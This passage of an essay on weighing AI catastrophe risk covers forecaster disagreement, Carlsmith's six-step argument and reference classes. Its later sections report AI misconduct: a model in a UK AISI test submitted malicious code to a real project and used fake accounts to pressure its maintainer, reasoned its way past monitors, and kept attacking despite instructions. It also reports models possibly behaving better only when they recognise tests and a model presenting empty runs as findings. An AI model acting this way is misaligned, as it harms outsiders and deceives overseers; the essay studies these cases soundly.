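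If we apply Lifton's features loosely, they fit engineers as much as they fit rationalists. "Doomer" and "hype" can end a conversation as quickly as any phrase in *The Sequences*. Practitioners plainly don't meet the stricter criteria for a cult, because they read what they like and change jobs whenever they want, and nearly all worried AI researchers can do the same.

The debunking argument applies to calm as well as to fear. If an engineer would have been unworried whatever the evidence, because everyone she trained with was unworried, her calm has a Bayes factor of 1 too. The most informative views on either side come from people who went against the culture that formed them. Hinton and Bengio did so when they became alarmed in a profession that laughed at the idea. A safety researcher would deserve the same attention if the evidence persuaded her that the danger was small and she gave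 up the friends and funding that came with the cause as a result.

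## Compare the step-by-step argument with historical base rates

People can spend weeks on the other side's arguments and barely change their view. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned about one. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

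Part of the remaining gap comes from a difference in method. The concerned participants tended to take the inside view, reasoning through the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe. The sceptics leaned towards the outside view, asking how often similar forecasts have come true.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and that all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, recommended or approved them, and the foundation paid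 for the project. The team later published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far experts generally disagree. They also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. If AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive, that wouldn't count.

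The sceptics heard more of the opposing case than the concerned group did. They got extra reading on the danger and three sessions with experts on AI risk, and they spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their estimates because of what they had learned or thought about, and four lowered theirs. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

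Opponents in other fields seem to do somewhat better at changing each other's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for predictions about the year 2100.

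### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations: that the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different general worldviews.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement, because each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. But the sceptics' summary had one important gap. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that it left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and the omission is a reason to prefer "moderate".

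To test the explanation about 2030, participants looked for cruxes that would be settled by then. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then worked out what they would think if it didn't. These are the median answers for five of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group, if it happens / if not | Sceptics, if it happens / if not |
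|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

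The crux about evaluators such as METR was the best one for bringing the sides together. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from the evaluators finding nothing, which would reassure the concerned group. If they did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but the sceptics gave that finding only a 1% chance. AI agents have since broken out of a test environment, though that alone doesn't meet all three conditions. A reader on LessWrong complained to the Forecasting Research Institute that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

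Probability theory also limits how far the sceptics could expect to move. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will soon put it at 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Confident sceptics must expect that future evidence won't move them much, but they may still be wrong about what that evidence will be.

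The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't react at all if well-known safety researchers became less worried. The row on mathematics also helps explain why AI's later success with famous open problems need not have changed anyone's mind about the danger.

Participants disagreed about whether some events would be evidence for or against a catastrophe. If AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four wouldn't change their estimate. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

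The answers were also unstable. The concerned participants' median probability of catastrophe after a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents was 37% when they had about ten minutes to consider the question, but 17% when they had about an hour. The lower figure was below their estimate without any incidents.

### A thousand years instead of a hundred

The groups came much closer to agreeing when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

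| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The concerned group thus saw a 40% chance of something terrible and the sceptics 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this finding. The comparison deserves some caution, because miserable lives are a much milder outcome than extinction and nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Still, it shows that many sceptics don't think AI is harmless. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force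 shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption by society.

Anyone told that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely should ask whether the speaker means this century or ever. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The remaining disagreement was about which claim needs extraordinary evidence. The sceptics started from the slow pace at which the world usually changes and humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after a more intelligent species arrived, and thought it would be extraordinary for humanity to stay safe alongside something more intelligent than itself.

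### The argument in six steps

The best-known detailed version of the inside view is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy. He divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Main reason it might fail |
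|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans ahead, understands what power would let it do, and beats the best people at work such as science or strategy | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| They have strong reasons to build it | 80% | Collections of narrower tools may do the same jobs |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people would still want to use | 40% | Training may remove most of the tendency to seek power, and tests may catch the rest |
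| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents would come first and people would respond |
| The damage grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI might create a good future |

Multiplying the six gives:

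0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Small changes to the steps make a large difference to the result. Someone who is ten points more worried about each of the first five gets:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.120, or about 12%

Someone ten points less worried about each step gets 1.8%. Two people could agree closely on every step and still reach answers nearly seven times apart. Carlsmith found his own estimates similarly unstable. His low and high guesses gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

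The table also shows how much recent progress in AI should change the estimate. If a reader becomes certain of the first two steps and keeps the other probabilities the same, the total rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. Progress in capability can therefore at most double Carlsmith's original figure, unless it also changes the reader's view of control or of how people would respond. It might do that by leaving less time to fix mistakes, for example.

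Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, filled in his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had set one step too low and moved to about 4%. He thought the difference was tiny compared with the uncertainty. Agreement between two people in the same field is weak confirmation, and Carlsmith warns that most of the people he discusses AI with are in those discussions because they are worried about it.

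The 5% also covers only one kind of disaster. Carlsmith leaves out cases in which people use AI to seize power, and a commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* points out that a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category.

### Long chains, in both directions

Many sceptics in the collaboration distrusted the argument because it has so many steps. Every added detail is another way for a story to be wrong, even if it makes the story more convincing. Carlsmith partly agrees, writing that his argument feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that such forecasts generally fail, often for reasons nobody had discussed.

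Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is good protection against being carried away by a story, but it can also make almost anything look unlikely. If you split an event into ten stages and give each one 80%, the total is 11%, and with twenty stages it is 1%. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so the answer can depend on how many stages you choose. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's efforts, the people in charge are probably less competent than we would like, and the next step is more likely than it seems today.

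Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three steps, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that he was used to his six-step numbers by then, so the check is weak. The argument also has no natural number of steps. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides it differently, with separate claims that AI systems will develop bad goals, that they will seek power to achieve them, and that they will know whether they are in training or in use.

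A more basic reply is that safety may also need many things to go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might end up in catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks this biases readers towards low risk estimates. Suppose that lasting safety requires a technical method that works, companies willing to pay for it, governments that stop reckless competitors, and security that prevents theft. If each has an 80% chance given the others, all four happen only 41% of the time, which leaves a 59% chance of failure.

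The two calculations look alike, but in Carlsmith's humanity is safe if any step fails, while in the other it is in danger if any step fails. The arithmetic can't establish which default is right. A concerned speaker needs to show that a very capable AI would be dangerous unless people solved a difficult problem, and a sceptic needs to show that ordinary testing, competition and regulation would normally keep it safe.

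Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who has the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned side has to use long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it is coming, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another reader accepted this but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. On this view, an argument that fails to persuade careful people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough.

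That failure should lower a listener's confidence in the argument. It would be stronger evidence if the superforecasters had built their track records on distant and unprecedented events, or had been less surprised by the speed of AI progress.

### Which history to count

The outside view also requires guesswork, because someone has to decide what AI is similar to. The table gives rough figures for some comparison classes.

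| Comparison class | Record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The human species | About 300,000 years without extinction | About 0.025% for extinction by 2100 |
| Every invention with a US patent | More than 12 million, no extinctions | Less than 1 in 12 million per invention |
| Technologies that transformed society, such as writing, steam power and electricity | About two dozen, no extinctions | About 4% per technology |
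| Mammal species since 1500, living alongside people | Fewer than 2% extinct | 1% to 2% for extinction |
| Large mammals and other large animals in Australia after people arrived | Nearly 90% of genera extinct | A very high chance of extinction |
| Great apes | Every main kind survives, but people decide its future | Near certainty of losing power |

The 4% comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a short record. The rule adds two imaginary cases to the real ones, one with an extinction and one without, so no extinctions in 24 technologies gives 1 ÷ 26. The same rule gives less than 1 in 12 million for patents. Both classes consist of human inventions that haven't caused extinction, but the estimates differ by a factor of almost half a million because the patents include many minor inventions. Even the 4% depends mostly on the imaginary cases. If each technology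 had a 12% chance of causing extinction, a run of 24 without one would still happen about 5% of the time.

The comparison with other species can support different conclusions just as easily. Australia lost nearly all its largest land animals after people arrived, though scientists dispute how much climate contributed. Africa lost less than a fifth of its large genera, perhaps because its animals had evolved alongside people and learned to avoid them. Someone might choose Africa as the closer comparison if they expect AI to improve gradually, or Australia if they expect a sudden jump.

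Carlsmith gives good reasons not to rely too heavily on either. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice, so intelligence alone doesn't bring dominance. Chimpanzees also did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI and when to use it. One concerned participant in the collaboration lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out when humans appeared.

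Failed predictions of doom are another popular reference class. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and he was badly wrong. The sceptics in the collaboration mentioned the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so the worst fears were probably exaggerated.

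The record looks different if we count only warnings from scientists who had identified a physical mechanism. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. They were right, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out.

The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is almost useless as evidence, since nobody would have survived to record a correct one. The same is true of the first three rows of the table. Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative because people survive them and can count them.

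#### How the choice decides the answer

A reader who isn't sure which reference class AI belongs to can combine two. Suppose, using invented figures, that she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is like earlier technologies, which would give it a 0.1% chance of causing catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it is like the arrival of a more capable species, which would give it a 30% chance.

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 6.1%

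Nearly all of the total comes from the second class. To get down to the sceptics' 0.12%, she would have to put the chance that AI belongs in that class below 1 in 1,000. No count of past technologies can justify that, because the question is whether AI is relevantly different from them. She can answer it only by looking at what AI systems are and what they might do, so the outside view depends on an inside view for its most important estimate.

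It may therefore be more honest to state a range than a single figure. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates why with a die that you have only partly examined. You know that one side has a star and that three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. Uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance, and a single probability hides how much of it there is.

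### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on past technologies and also give a reason to expect AI to follow the same pattern. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society as electricity did, but over decades and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing better AI models, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is limited by how quickly people and institutions change. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested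 it, and failures like that make doctors more careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the paper clip argument directly. They argue that a machine could take over the world's resources only if it already had a lot of power, and people don't give power to machines that haven't worked reliably in smaller jobs. If you sent a robot to fetch paper clips as fast as possible and it ran red lights or robbed the shop, you would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. People can also limit what a system is allowed to do, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery. This argument doesn't assume that AI will stay stupid or that progress will stop, so it is much stronger than the claim that software has no will.

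This argument is weakest when a system understands the tests. An AI that wanted power could behave perfectly in small jobs to be given a larger one, and Carlsmith notes that it might go on behaving well long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that researchers can solve. They may be right, but the history of electricity gives little support to a prediction about one line of research. Carlsmith also points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but, unlike an AI seeking power, does not try to spread.

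Slow adoption protects people less in some places than in others. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model for research on the day it finishes training. So far the evidence fits both sides. AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, while its effects on employment and economic output have stayed small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The small effects are a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic upheaval, but they don't show that a model running on a company's own computers would stay under control.

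### Doubts about runaway progress

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses human intelligence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress also tends to be limited by whichever part of the process is hardest to speed up, such as building factories or waiting for experiments.

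The dispute depends on how quickly the research needed for each advance grows. As a simplified example, suppose that each time AI's ability doubles, the amount of research it can do doubles too. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, it will arrive sooner, and progress will accelerate. If it takes more than twice as much, each doubling will take longer than the one before, and progress will slow. People who assume that self-improvement must keep accelerating have skipped this question, and Thorstad is right to press them on it.

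His argument is weaker against the overall case for danger. Carlsmith avoids relying on an extremely rapid rise in ability or on a single system that dominates the world, so his steps could all happen without a singularity. A slower rise would make some of them less likely, because people would have more time to notice problems and respond. Even if ideas get harder to find, progress could still be fast for a while as companies add huge numbers of AI researchers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before fits either a lasting acceleration or a burst that ends when the easier ideas run out.

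In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the mathematical results people cite as proof that AI will tend to seek power fall well short of showing this. Such a proof would be hard to give. Even if power helps with most of the goals a machine could have, developers don't choose goals at random. They train for particular behaviour, so whether AI seeks power depends on which goals that training produces. A concerned reader can accept this and still worry, since Carlsmith put the step about safety being so difficult at only 40%. But she shouldn't treat instrumental convergence as a theorem about real AI systems.

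### Signs that someone is misusing a method

A speaker is probably misusing the inside view if he keeps adding detail to his story without becoming less confident in it. It is also a bad sign if he gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, learns that one of the necessary steps is half as likely as he thought, and still says 50%, because then he isn't basing his estimate on the steps. It also matters whether he trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that if concerned people accept such arguments only about AI, they may be making a special exception for an idea they are attached to.

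People who misuse the outside view usually present a single comparison class as the obvious one. They should be able to name another class that gives a less convenient answer and explain why they give it less weight. Calling AI "just another technology" or "a new species" assumes the main point in dispute. It is also a mistake to treat a short record without disasters as proof that the chance of one is zero, or to count as evidence a record that could only have come out one way.

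A listener can test either side by asking for an estimate made with the other method. A concerned researcher should be able to say which past cases AI most resembles and what happened in them. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should be able to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's six steps that multiply to 0.1%. If he thinks the first two are nearly certain, as many people now do, and keeps the last at 95%, the middle three must average about 10% each. He can then explain which of those three he thinks so unlikely and why.

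## Check the concern against how AI systems have behaved

In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, but researchers had few at the time. By late 2026 they had measurements and several real incidents, some of which bear on the middle steps of Carlsmith's argument. The weight each deserves depends on its Bayes factor for an existential catastrophe this century.

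### What AI can do, and what it still does badly

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

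The rate of growth is more reliable than the number of hours. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that one tenfold increase, from 3 minutes to 30, was much easier for AI than the next, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

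Models are much weaker where success takes judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Epoch AI tried models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs came back empty. GPT-6 Astra then presented the empty runs as a key finding about those models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt,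 and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent now completes only 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, up from 2.5% when the test came out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of only about 18 months (five doublings). But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which is a good argument against expecting superintelligence next year.

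It is harder to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress had doubled, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders can't check that extrapolation against the redacted evidence.

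All this should move people who doubted that very capable AI would arrive this century, but hardly those who already expected it.

### An attack on real people during a test

The evidence on how AI systems have behaved is newer, and it bears on goals and control. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. That leaves one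 case in the other 79 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

Nothing suggests that the model was pursuing anything beyond solving its puzzle. That fits the paper clip argument, in which the goal is just as narrow. But AISI had asked the model to hack something, removed protections that come with released products, and left internet access open.

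Mythos 5 referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had reasonably mistaken them for characters, the episode would show little about its goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the run from just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet access, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add signs that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

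Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 made these invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing the task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

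This kind of reasoning could also mislead the people and programs that monitor AI, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning will find an explanation of why the action is acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident at the company.

### Other models in similar situations

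To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the same team put eight models through 100 simulated challenges in which they could attack an outsider. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
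| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models made at least one attempt, so the behavior seen in the July attack isn't limited to one model. A model's reasons for stopping matter as much as how often it attempts an attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude might carry it out.

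The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing them. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the better behaviour is real improvement and how much comes from having learned to recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

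A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that it's in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate how badly it would behave on the real internet. AISI's researchers still recommend treating bad conduct in simulations as important evidence, because in July a model said its targets were simulated when they were real.

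### A model that considers its own training

Carlsmith worried about an AI that behaves well until misbehaving is worth the risk. To do this during training, a model would have to reason about how its actions affect what training does to it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports some of this reasoning in a Chinese model. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but they weren't looking for this reasoning. In ordinary tests that didn't mention training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might become more likely in future models if training reinforced it.

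In these examples the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way, by acting well in training and differently afterwards. Their best guess is that the model's reasoning grew out of an elaborate habit of working out what training rewards.

GLM-5.3 weakens one objection to the case that AI is dangerous, namely that a machine reasoning about its own training is far-fetched. But it provides no example of a model using that reasoning against its developers.

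### Early signs, or faults that testing catches

Someone who is already worried will see all this as the problem theorists predicted. They argued for years that a capable system with a narrow goal would deceive people and override their interests when that helped. In 2026 a leading model did both, and its training had not taught it to act on what it could say when asked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this reading some support. It attributes the company's incidents to poor security and two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. So the company knew about them and hadn't fixed them.

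A sceptic can reply that tests are meant to find such faults. The models were attempting hacking challenges without their usual safeguards, the damage was small, and the developers found the faults, published them and released models that do better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which told the models they had no internet access when, by mistake, they did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

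That number is less reassuring than it looks. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone, since the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and only 9.2 million went on to the second. Claude itself did the second-stage review. The company's first search had also missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August.

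If the misconduct seen so far reflects ordinary faults, serious misconduct should become rarer in both tests and real use, even as models improve. If it is an early sign of a deeper problem, misconduct should fall mainly in situations that models recognise as tests, and appear elsewhere. Researchers could learn a lot from tests that models can't distinguish from real work, but such tests are getting harder to build.

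#### What daily use adds

Practitioners have good evidence about AI capabilities. The team at Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, put more than 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) through GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. In the same post, they wrote that they "aren't qualified" to discuss its scientific and cybersecurity benchmarks. In saying so, they showed the sense of when to defer that Levy and Varley look for in people who judge outside their field.

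Practitioners can say how rare bad behaviour is in ordinary work. An engineer who has supervised 10,000 tasks without seeing anything like the July attack can be about 95% confident that the rate of such attacks in her kind of work is below 3 in 10,000. This supports the sceptical reading, because a fault that appears only when someone removes the safeguards and asks for hacking is easier to contain. But at that rate, a company that runs a million such tasks a day could still have up to 300 attacks a day, and her experience covers only the conditions she works in.

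Practitioners can also provide evidence for the concern, sometimes without meaning to. Anyone who uses coding agents has probably seen one report a job as finished when it isn't. An engineer may call this an annoying bug, and it is, but it resembles the one-sided reasoning that AISI found, with much less at stake. Practitioners may also be seeing less of what models do. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes an agent that "works while I sleep". Someone who checks only the results in the morning knows whether the agent did the job, but not everything it did along the way.

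### How far the evidence should move people

The table gives one set of guesses about how likely each finding was. They are invented, and readers should replace them with their own.

| Finding by late 2026 | If AI will cause a catastrophe | If it won't | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take people a day or more | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A leading model attacks outsiders during a test | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
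| Newer models behave better in tests | 70% | 85% | 0.8 |
| A model reasons, unprompted, about its own training | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

None of the factors is large, because none of the findings would be surprising in a world that turns out fine. Even the attack has a factor of only 1.6, since new technologies have serious faults whether or not people go on to fix them. Better behaviour in tests is mildly reassuring, but it would also be common in a dangerous world if models were learning to recognise tests.

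Multiplying the four gives about 2.3. That is slightly too high because the findings overlap, since they all partly reflect models becoming more capable. A factor of 2 is simpler and probably fairer.

A sceptic who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Doubling them gives 2 to 99, or about 2%. A worried researcher who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 4, or about 33%.

| | Start | After one factor of 2 | After five |
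|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 2% | 24% |
| Worried researcher | 20% | 33% | 89% |

Both people accepted the same evidence, agreed on its strength and updated correctly, yet the gap between them grew from 19 percentage points to 31. The sceptic would need about five independent findings of this strength to reach the worried researcher's starting estimate, and by then the researcher would be close to 90%. The events of 2026 could therefore leave a sceptic's estimate low and sharply raise a worried researcher's, without the sceptic having ignored them or the researcher having panicked.

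In practice the two would also disagree about the factor. A sceptic who thinks the July attack was entirely a product of the test conditions should give it a factor of 1 and keep his estimate unchanged. He should then be able to describe an incident that would raise it, such as a similar attack by a released model with its safeguards on. The worried researcher should be able to name evidence that would lower her estimate. If models behaved well for a year in work they couldn't distinguish from ordinary use, and both people thought this half as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, her estimate would fall back from 33% to 20% and his from 2% to 1%.

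## Combine the judgements and decide how much concern they warrant

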